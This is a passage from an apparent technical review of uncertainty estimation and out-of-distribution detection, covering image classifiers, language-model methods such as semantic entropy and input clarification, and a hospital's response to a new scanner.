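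SONA needs no extra dataset, which Yoon and colleagues present as an advantage, but its information about what a barn or an airliner looks like comes from a generator that someone else trained on a great many images. It also needs a list of outside labels. Drawing that list from a large web collection instead of ImageNet lowered the near score only to 0.873, so the exact choice of list matters little. SONA also separates content from nuisance by region. This works better for a meadow behind a bird than for blur or dim light, which affect both the bird and the meadow.

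### What each method must know in advance

If two features never varied in the training data, that data alone can't show which one is the nuisance, so each method has to get that knowledge from another source or make an assumption instead.

| Method | What it needs about nuisance or novelty | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP and DDU | Nothing | Distance between inputs reflects a difference in content |
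| Density at a middle layer | Nothing | Some layer keeps signs of novelty and has dropped most nuisances |
| Reweighting and the independence penalty | The nuisance in every training image, or a stand-in | Every class appears with every value of the nuisance |
| Training on corruptions | A way to produce the nuisance | The change never alters the right answer |
| The covariance prior | Nothing | Whatever never varied in training is a nuisance |
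| Outlier exposure | Examples of new content | Future novelties resemble the examples |
| SONA | Labels for outside content, and a trained generator | Content and nuisance occupy different regions |

The methods that need no extra information are the easiest to apply, but each can fail without any sign of it. The covariance prior can miss novelty because it treats an unfamiliar direction as harmless, while the distance bound can mistake a nuisance for novelty because it preserves a change in lighting as faithfully as a change of animal.

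The remaining methods need a list, so it matters whether people can write it. The owner of a wildlife camera can name most of what will degrade its pictures, such as fog, rain, darkness, a dirty lens and a shaking post, and can photograph or simulate nearly all of it, but nobody can list every animal that might walk past. Methods that need examples of the nuisance therefore require something the owner can mostly supply, while outlier exposure depends on guesses about the animals. SONA depends less on those guesses, since its performance held up when its labels came from a different source.

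The methods can also be combined, since Liu and colleagues found that SNGP adds to the benefit of training on altered images. Training on the altered images may make the network shrink those particular changes, while the bound keeps it from shrinking all other changes to nothing.

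## Does the requirement carry over to language models?

Language models work with text, which has its own nuisances. Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot in which year a nature reserve called Southwood opened. The table shows what the terms used for the wildlife camera correspond to in this example.

| | Wildlife camera | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Fog, blur | Typing errors, formatting, a paraphrase |
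| New content | A badger | A question about facts the model never learned |
| Source of aleatoric uncertainty | Fog that hides the animal | A question with more than one reading |

Under the requirement, the chatbot's epistemic uncertainty should be high if it never learned anything about Southwood, and it shouldn't change when the visitor misspells "opened". If the visitor writes only "the reserve" and there are two nearby, even a chatbot that knows both opening dates can't tell which one the visitor wants. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a richer input would remove it, just as a heat-sensing camera might see through fog. The chatbot can get that input by asking which reserve the visitor means.

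### Where the translation strains

Large models train on so much text that most everyday noise, including typing errors, is probably familiar to them. The amount of text also makes new content hard to identify, because researchers can rarely search all of it for a fact. Many tests therefore treat a wrong answer as a sign of missing knowledge. But a model can also be wrong because it learned a common misconception very well, or because it made a reasoning error.

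Rewording a question or making a typing error in it can change its content. "When was Southwood founded?" may have a different answer from "When did Southwood open?", and a single wrong digit can turn 1966 into 1996. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model paraphrased 285 prompts, and the researchers excluded the 23 paraphrases (8%) that failed a check by either of two judges.

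Questions with several right answers don't fit the table. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts them as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) treats them separately, because someone asked to name a desert animal can pick any of a dozen with complete confidence. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models.

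### Semantic entropy

A model can also phrase one answer in many ways. If we measured the spread of its exact sentences, a model that varied its wording would look uncertain about facts it knows. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures the spread of meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
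3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c|x), where x is the question.
4. Calculate the entropy −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x).

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can serve as an estimate of p(c|x). The table applies this version to two questions, each with ten invented answers.

| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy of sentences (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
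|---|---|---|---|
| What is a badger's burrow called? | "A sett" (5), "It's called a sett" (3), "The burrow is a sett" (2) | 1.49 | 0 |
| In which year did Southwood open? | "1962" (4), "1971" (3), "1985" (3) | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The entropy of the sentences is nearly the same for both questions. Only the semantic entropy shows that the model keeps giving the same answer to one of them.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using models that are now old, such as Llama 2. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

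The method has several limitations. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time, semantic entropy is zero. The grouping can also be too fine. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", treating the model as uncertain about a date it had right. A small sample can also miss rare meanings. A meaning that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites work showing that the discrete approximation based on shares underestimates semantic entropy.

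Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. An ambiguous question can make a model's answers vary as much as a gap in its knowledge does.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two by varying the question. One language model writes several clarifications, such as "the reserve means Southwood". The model under test then answers each clarified version, and the method averages the resulting predictions. With C for the clarification and Y for the answer, the total uncertainty splits into

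H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + E[H(Y|x,C)]

This is the ensemble formula with C in place of the parameters θ, which reverses the roles of the two terms. Disagreement indicates ignorance in an ensemble, where the model varies and the input stays fixed, but it indicates ambiguity here, because only the reading of the question varies.

In the following invented example, the visitor could mean Northwood or Southwood with equal chance.

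| Question | Answer for Northwood | Answer for Southwood | Total (bits) | From ambiguity (bits) | Remainder (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the reserve open? (both dates known) | 1950 | 1962 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| When did the reserve open? (Southwood's date unknown) | 1950 | 1962 or 1971 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| When did Southwood open? (date unknown) | – | 1962 or 1971 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

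The top and bottom rows have the same total, but in one case the visitor needs to clarify the question, and in the other the model needs to look up the date.

Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, which contains both ambiguous and clear questions. Their ambiguity score identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.898 when the clarifications came from the dataset's annotations. Semantic entropy scored 0.549. They also built a makeshift ensemble by giving one model different sets of examples in the prompt, and its aleatoric estimate scored 0.536. So the method works well when someone supplies the right interpretations, and much of the difficulty is finding them.

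The remainder is a less reliable measure of ignorance. Hou and colleagues say that it departs from the traditional definition of epistemic uncertainty, and that treating it as epistemic assumes ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. If the question is "Will this fair coin land heads?", clarifying it changes nothing, so the full one bit of uncertainty stays in the remainder even though the model has nothing left to learn.

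Some methods paraphrase the question instead of clarifying it. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes both as ways to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but they measure different things. True paraphrases, unlike clarifications, must have the same right answer. For example, a chatbot might answer "1962" to "When did Southwood open?" and "1971" to "What year did Southwood open?" A better-trained model would give the same answer to both, so the disagreement is a form of epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy would miss it if the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same wording, because the method samples answers to only one wording.

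### Tests on newer models

*Why Don't You Know?* tests how well 16 uncertainty scores work when different sources of uncertainty mix. It uses 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question is clear and has a single right answer, another has several acceptable answers, and the third is too vague to answer without clarification. A response to a vague question counts as correct only if it asks for clarification, which the models almost never did.

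The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong responses. "Stated confidence" means that the researchers asked the model how sure it was.

| Score and model | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and vague, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
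| Stated confidence, GPT-4.1 | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 |

On clear questions with one answer, uncertainty comes mainly from missing knowledge, and uncertainty scores tend to rise when the model is wrong. The scores are less reliable on other questions. When N answers are equally good, the model may give each a probability of 1/N, which produces an entropy of log N even if it knows them all. When a question is vague, models tend to pick one reading and stick to it, so their uncertainty is lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

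Llama 3.1 8B did not show the drop on questions with several answers. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that small models may have learned only one valid answer and keep repeating it, while larger ones spread their probability over several. If so, learning more facts can raise a model's uncertainty score, when epistemic uncertainty should fall.

Newer models still have the problem. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only scores that don't need the model's internal probabilities. They rated each score by how well it selects wrong answers for rejection, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For GPT-5.6, the rating for stated confidence fell from 0.478 on single-answer questions to 0.209 on questions with several valid answers, and the rating for the number of distinct meanings among sampled answers fell from 0.340 to −0.029.

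*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing which questions are ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, uncertainty score and dataset it tested. However, its method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Confidence when knowledge runs out

A chatbot can decline to answer, which an ordinary classifier can't. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared confidence on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Confidence was close to zero when the model didn't attempt an answer but high when it answered wrongly, so it tracked whether the model declined but was little help in detecting wrong answers.

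Some of those errors may happen because a new question resembles a familiar one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. In 8% of the wrong responses, the model answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Similarly, a classifier might label a badger "fox" because it relies on familiar features and misses the one that matters.

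The researchers also counted how often wrong responses expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models did so for 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's for 14% and OpenAI's for 7%. These figures can't show whether models express more doubt when they know less, because the researchers didn't count doubt in correct responses, and a model that hedged every response would score 100%.

### Does harmless rewording change the answer?

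Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much confidence changes when only the instructions change, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They compared only answers with the same meaning. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o.

Confidence barely changed. On two of the datasets, SciQ and PopQA, its standard deviation across ten versions of the instructions averaged between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the method. For stated confidence, it was at most 0.02.

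But confidence also barely changed when the model gave answers with *different* meanings to the same question. On average, stated confidence differed between such answers by only 0.03 more on SciQ and 0.07 more on PopQA than it did between equivalent answers. A chatbot might say "1962" once and "1971" another time and claim to be 90% sure both times. Confidence may therefore stay flat under rewording partly because the scores respond to very little.

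Some such scores may still detect missing knowledge. One of the ten methods, P(IK), reads only the question and predicts whether the model knows the answer. It gives every answer to the same question the same score, yet it separated right from wrong answers on PopQA with an AUROC of 0.82. A score like this can rise on new content without depending on which answer the model gives. The study left out methods that compare samples, such as semantic entropy, and it didn't reword the questions or add typos.

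*When Protection Overrides Consequences* did reword whole prompts, which posed choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It found no statistically reliable change in four models' choices across the 262 accepted paraphrases. The paper measured choices, not confidence, and warns that other rewordings might still have an effect.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests consistency more strictly. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, and the prompts in a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The table compares how often a model is right on one try with how often it is right on all 16 tries at a family (four per prompt).

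| Model | Right on one try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |

Some drop is inevitable, since one mistake in 16 fails the whole family, so the pattern of mistakes is more informative. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. A model that lacked the ability a family tests should fail several. Kelly and colleagues also attribute about half of the shortfall to prompts that a model failed on every run, and half to answers that varied from run to run. Repeated sampling can reveal the varying answers, but it may miss the consistent failures if the model keeps making the same mistake.

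Asking several models doesn't always help either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, although the 18 made few mistakes in total on the other three prompts.

These results reflect more than the effect of harmless rewording. The changes preserve the logic of a task but can alter its right answer, so some of them change the content. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects. On families without images, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries 83% to 97% of the time.

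### Noisy examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Wrong labels in those examples are an unusual kind of noise, because they are both part of the input and evidence about what the task is.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task is a rule z = ax + by, where the sum wraps around so that z is always one of 29 numbers. The prompt gives 32 examples of x, y and z but never a and b. The network has to work out the rule and find z for a final pair of x and y. The researchers replaced a growing share of the example answers with random numbers and left the final pair clean.

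The posterior was estimated in two ways. IVON learns a bell curve for every weight during training. The version of the Laplace approximation used in the experiments fits a bell curve to the last layer's weights after ordinary training. With both methods, accuracy fell as the noise increased, while aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose. Epistemic uncertainty rose more with Laplace than with IVON.

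The rise in aleatoric uncertainty slightly surprised Qchohi and Rossi. They had expected mainly epistemic uncertainty to rise, because noisy examples make the rule harder to infer, while aleatoric uncertainty should reflect only noise that more context could not remove. Their definition of epistemic uncertainty as disagreement about the network's *weights* explains the result more simply than the mixing of the two estimates often seen in image models. Doubt about a and b can remain even when the weights are fixed, so it counts as aleatoric under this definition. Adding more clean examples to the prompt lowered aleatoric uncertainty, which fits this explanation.

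The noise meets the definition of a nuisance because it never changes the right answer to the final question, but whether it acts as one depends on how much of it there is. With half of the example answers replaced, about 17 of the 32 would still fit the true rule, while only about one would fit a typical wrong rule. An ideal reasoner who knew about the noise could therefore identify the rule with almost no doubt. With every answer replaced, the examples carry no information about the rule, and the final answer could be any of the 29 numbers. As with fog thick enough to hide the animal, aleatoric uncertainty should then rise, in this case to about 4.9 bits.

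The rise in epistemic uncertainty doesn't violate the requirement, because the networks had trained only on clean examples and the noise was unfamiliar. A fair test would train them on prompts with noisy examples and check whether the rise disappears. Qchohi and Rossi interpret the smaller rise under IVON as greater robustness to corrupted context. But IVON also trains the network differently and estimates uncertainty over all of its weights, so the comparison can't show which of the two estimates is closer to the true posterior.

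## Should uncertainty rise on a corruption the model has never met?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's uncertainty should rise when known content appears under an unfamiliar corruption, such as a fox photographed through a cracked lens. Some think it should stay flat because a good model should recognise the fox anyway, while others think it should rise because nobody has checked that the model can.

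A hospital faces the same question when it replaces a scanner. Suppose its classifier sorts brain scans into four diagnoses and is right 90% of the time on scans from the old machine. The new machine produces slightly different contrast and grain, and none of the training scans came from it. On the first morning, the staff don't know whether the classifier will still be right 90% of the time or only 45%.

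*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in scanner settings notably worsened predictions of cancer survival, and that standard detectors can fail in such cases.

### Counting new conditions as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that detectors should flag only new classes. They reason that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, and that a detector works against this aim if it rejects a known object because the lighting or contrast is new. *COOkeD* (2025) takes the same position, arguing that the classifier should be able to handle known classes whose appearance has changed.

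Their benchmark design, full-spectrum detection, uses four groups of test images: ordinary images like those in training, known classes in new conditions, new classes that resemble the known ones, and new classes that look very different. A detector should accept the first two groups and flag the others. In the medical benchmark, a classifier looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a Spanish image bank. X-rays from two other sources, one of them a medical school in Hannover, count as known content in new conditions. Bone X-rays, CT scans and everyday photographs count as new content.

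Yang and colleagues also propose a score, SEM, that tries to cancel out the conditions:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

The first term, p(x), measures how typical the network's final features are, which reflect both content and style. The second term, p(xₙ), measures how typical the style alone is, using the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. If content and style are independent, the subtraction leaves only how typical the content is, so a high score means the content is familiar.

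Suppose an ordinary scan has log p(x) = −20 and log p(xₙ) = −10, so its SEM is −10. If the new machine lowers both terms by 30, SEM is still −10. If a new disease lowers only log p(x) by 30, SEM falls to −40.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting new content when the familiar images include known classes in new conditions.

| Known content | New content | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | SEM |
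|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 0.325 | 0.791 | 0.967 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.397 | 0.604 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | CIFAR-100 objects | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.747 |
| Chest X-rays | CT scans | 0.113 | 0.812 | 0.995 |
| Chest X-rays | Bone X-rays | 0.321 | 0.787 | 0.950 |
| Chest X-rays | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.411 | 0.771 | 0.525 |

Confidence separated letters from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.888 when the only familiar images were ordinary handwritten digits, but this fell to 0.325 when house numbers and digits from another collection also counted as familiar. On the first test, a score based on style alone reached 0.998, so a detector could pass it without responding to content. Researchers still use full-spectrum tests, as in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

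SEM performed close to chance when the X-ray classifier's new content was everyday photographs. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a very unusual style lowers log p(xₙ), which raises the score unless log p(x) falls as far. If the new scanner lowered log p(xₙ) by 30 but log p(x) by only 5, SEM would be +15, and the new scans would seem more familiar than the training scans.

The main objection to this position is that it assumes the classifier works. The benchmark counts every Hannover X-ray as familiar, whether or not the classifier diagnoses it correctly. If the classifier's accuracy at the hospital has halved, so that it gets 550 of every 1,000 scans wrong, a detector that meets this standard perfectly will still raise no alarm.

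In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, then tested them on photographs with ink. The ink doesn't change the diagnosis, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 with black. The researchers conclude that a detector should flag such images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise says that detectors should catch covariate shifts because these can make a network unreliable.

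Existing detectors didn't reliably find the ink marks that reduced accuracy. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink. Most of the 40 detectors in the study found marks more easily when the ink was closer in colour to a lesion, so they often did better on red ink than on black.

### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

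Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector's response to an image in new conditions should depend on whether the classifier gets that image right. For a classifier f, an image x and its right answer y, the detector should accept x if f(x) = y and flag it otherwise. Giving every image in new conditions the same response would be right only if f classified all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly.

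The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained with CLIP. It gives each network's accuracy on images of ImageNet classes in new conditions, and the share of those images that passed a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 accepted (%) | CLIP accuracy (%) | CLIP accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer photographs | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
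| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| Other artistic styles | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| Photographs chosen to cause errors | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

Neither blanket rule works well here. Accepting every sketch would mean accepting wrong answers from ResNet-50 on three out of four. Flagging every image in another artistic style would discard the correct answers CLIP gives on 61% of them. The bottom row is an extreme case because it consists of images that networks had confidently misclassified. Even so, the threshold accepted more than four-fifths of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong.

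When the lighting and the settings of a real camera change, a classifier also gets some pictures right and others wrong. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents *ImageNet-ES*, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images displayed on a screen, taken under different lighting and camera settings. With the lights on, a ResNet-50 was right 79% of the time in the best settings and 4.5% in the worst. Detector scores for these pictures spread across the whole range from familiar to new. ViM, which was best at detecting new classes, tended to accept as familiar the pictures from settings where accuracy was close to zero. The classifier's plain confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but no detector did well at both that and detecting new classes.

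Averly and Chao's rule depends on whether f(x) = y, which nobody knows when the scan arrives. Researchers can use the rule to grade a detector afterwards, but not to work out how to build one. The hospital can estimate overall accuracy by having a radiologist check 100 scans from the new machine. The standard error would be 3 percentage points if accuracy is 90% and 5 if it is 45%, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. But the check wouldn't reveal which of the next 1,000 diagnoses are wrong.

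The rule can also accept a picture because of a lucky guess. A badger fits no known label, so it always counts as an error, but an Arctic fox fits the label "fox". If the classifier happens to choose that label, the rule accepts the picture, even though a small change of pose might have produced "dog". Wizgall and colleagues' posterior risk avoids this by averaging over all the plausible labels.

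A third problem is that errors don't come only from ignorance. If familiar fog makes a picture equally likely to be a fox or a dog, the classifier will be right about half the time by chance. Following the rule would then mean accepting about half of these pictures and flagging the rest, although nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two halves. The rule is therefore a better target for total uncertainty than for epistemic uncertainty.

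### Staying uncertain until there is evidence

On the Bayesian view, epistemic uncertainty should reflect what the model has evidence for, not whether its answer is right. Training data alone can't show whether a feature that never varied is content or nuisance, so uncertainty should rise on the new scans until further data or prior knowledge shows that the change is harmless.

Suppose the hospital predicted a severity score with a linear model like the one for shoulder height, plus a feature that is 0 for the old machine and 1 for the new one. If the prior variance of that feature's weight is 1, every scan from the new machine gets an extra epistemic variance of 1, whether or not the machine affects the answer. If all the other weights are known, n labelled scans from the new machine reduce this extra variance to 1/(1 + n), which is about 0.02 after 50 labels.

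The variance falls at the same rate in both cases, but the new weight ends up near zero if the machine makes no difference and corrects for the shift if the machine changes the severity score. The correction helps patients only if the hospital updates the model it uses. An old classifier left in service would make the same errors, however low the updated model's uncertainty. Labels also can't restore any diagnostic detail that the new machine loses.

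If the hospital waits for evidence and holds back every uncertain scan while accuracy is still 90%, it delays 900 correct diagnoses for every 1,000 scans it holds back. Almost every scan is also new in some respect, since it may show a new patient or come from a new version of the machine's software. A model that gave every such difference a wide prior would always be uncertain. The Bayesian view therefore needs a prior that encodes which differences are likely to matter, like the engineer's prior for the camera's background pixel.

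### Is the classifier's output the wrong place to look?

Li and colleagues argue that developers must choose between generalising to a change and detecting it. With images from other hospitals, for example, they say people may prefer a model that keeps working to one that only reports a difference. The conflict they see in training on altered images also applies to a network's design. A convolutional network, for instance, responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the image, so its predictions are a poor signal that something has moved.

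The conflict would be clearest in a network that gave identical outputs for the same patient on both machines. Any score computed from those outputs would also be identical, so its AUROC for telling the machines apart would be exactly 0.5.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to the hospital's case. A classifier learned to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain MRI scans, with all scans from one scanner model withheld from training. The reported results pool these scans with another type of MRI, so they don't isolate the effect of the scanner. Confidence had an AUROC of only 0.37 for detecting the unfamiliar scans, which means the classifier tended to be *more* confident on them than on familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the network's final features, reached 0.96, so the features contained strong evidence of the change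 that the predictions didn't reflect.

The argument is strongest when generalisation succeeds. If the hospital's accuracy is still 90%, the predictions have probably changed little, and it does little harm that they can't be used to detect the new machine. If accuracy has halved, the predictions must have changed, and they may contain signs of trouble. In Averly and Chao's tests, plain confidence was generally the best of five scores at separating right from wrong answers in new conditions. But a changed prediction can also be confidently wrong, as the photographs chosen to cause errors show.

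The table applies the four positions to 1,000 scans from the new machine, before anyone has checked a diagnosis.

| Position | If accuracy is still 90% | If accuracy is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions are familiar | Accept every scan, including 100 errors | Accept every scan, including 550 errors |
| Flag this classifier's errors | Flag 100 scans, if anyone could identify them | Flag 550 scans, if anyone could identify them |
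| Stay uncertain until there is evidence | Raise uncertainty on every scan, though 900 answers are right | Raise uncertainty on every scan, though 450 answers are right |
| Don't rely on predictions to detect the change | Predictions may not change, and needn't | Predictions may reveal some errors, but the hospital needs another check |

The positions suit different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tolerance is a sensible aim when developers train the classifier, and Averly and Chao's rule is a sensible way to grade it once labels exist. On the first morning, the hospital has neither labels nor proof that the training worked. The Bayesian view fits that situation best, provided that the harm of 550 wrong diagnoses outweighs the work of checking 100 scans.

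### Reporting conditions and content separately

Part of the dispute arises because one score is used to detect two different problems. If a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine, the staff need to check the classifier's accuracy and perhaps retrain it, whereas an unfamiliar disease requires a radiologist to look at that patient's scan. The staff can't tell from a high score alone which response is needed.

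*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. When a score gives the same value to many different inputs, different input distributions can produce the same distribution of scores, and no test based on that score alone can tell those input distributions apart.

Their alternative, DISC, produces many numbers for each image. It adds noise to the image at several strengths, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on familiar images, and compares the noisy and restored versions by their pixels, structure, texture and other properties. The researchers trained a small network on these numbers to classify unfamiliar images by kind. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the kinds included mirror images, images with blacked-out pixels, and butterflies.

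| Input to the small network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score from ten standard detectors | 0.529 | 0.235 |
| All ten scores together | 0.708 | 0.337 |
| DISC | 0.713 | 0.620 |

Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from using more than one score, since combining ten ordinary scores worked almost as well as DISC. The small network also had labelled examples of every kind of shift, so the experiment doesn't show that it could recognise a new disease or a new machine as such if neither resembled those examples. DISC is also slower than ordinary detectors.

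A hospital could instead run a separate monitor to detect new conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues recommend testing how well detectors tell familiar conditions from new ones, instead of grouping the two together as full-spectrum tests do. They argue that medical data are often too scarce for a model to generalise well, so detecting new conditions may be more useful. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes such a monitor, which learns the usual image statistics of X-rays and flags departures from them.

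The simplest way to detect a new scanner may be to check the scan's file, which normally records the machine that made it. Anthony and colleagues note that such records can reveal a new device or site but not an ink mark, which a monitor has to find in the image. Detecting a shift from the image can be hard. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), which counts a different imaging device as out-of-distribution, reports that advanced detectors tend to fail on such shifts.

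A warning about conditions can also prompt someone to take a better picture. In Baek and colleagues' study, a small network was right 51% of the time with the camera's automatic exposure and 84% with the best manual settings.

### Where do conditions end and content begin?

Giving separate signals for changed conditions and new content requires deciding which changes count as which, and that depends on the task. In another of Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, a classifier identified surgical instruments in video from inside the body. Surgical smoke often filled only the parts of the picture without instruments, and several detectors barely responded to moderate smoke. The researchers point out that smoke would probably matter more if the task were to identify organs, because it could hide or alter their features.

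It is also unclear whether a different type of scan counts as new content. A classifier trained on X-rays may cope with a low-contrast X-ray but will probably fail on a CT scan of the same patient. Both are covariate shifts by the usual definition, because the diagnosis is the same, but Gutbrod and colleagues group CT scans with new content when they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the CT scans that count as new content come from a COVID-19 collection, so at least some of them presumably show the disease the classifier was trained to find.

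*Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) defines an input as out-of-distribution if it falls outside the classifier's "intended distribution", meaning the inputs the classifier is meant to handle. This distribution can be much broader than the training data. A classifier of sitting and flying birds should handle a bird sitting on snow, even if every sitting bird in training was on a tree. But a picture too blurred or dark for anyone to label counts as out-of-distribution. A picture of a known object therefore becomes out-of-distribution once blur hides the content, even if the training data included equally blurred pictures, in which case the blur should raise only aleatoric uncertainty.

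Their detector finds the pixels that belong to a known class and scores only those. With an AUROC of 0.985, it detected photographs too poor to label, while treating clear photographs from the same outside source as familiar. Like SONA, it relies on the content having its own region of the picture, whereas a new scanner changes the contrast of the whole brain.

A better scanner can even introduce new content. If it shows lesions too small for the old scanner to capture, the images contain features that were absent from the classifier's training data, even when the patient's disease is one of its known classes. A monitor for imaging conditions would flag the new scanner, but the hospital would still need to find out whether the small lesions change the diagnosis.
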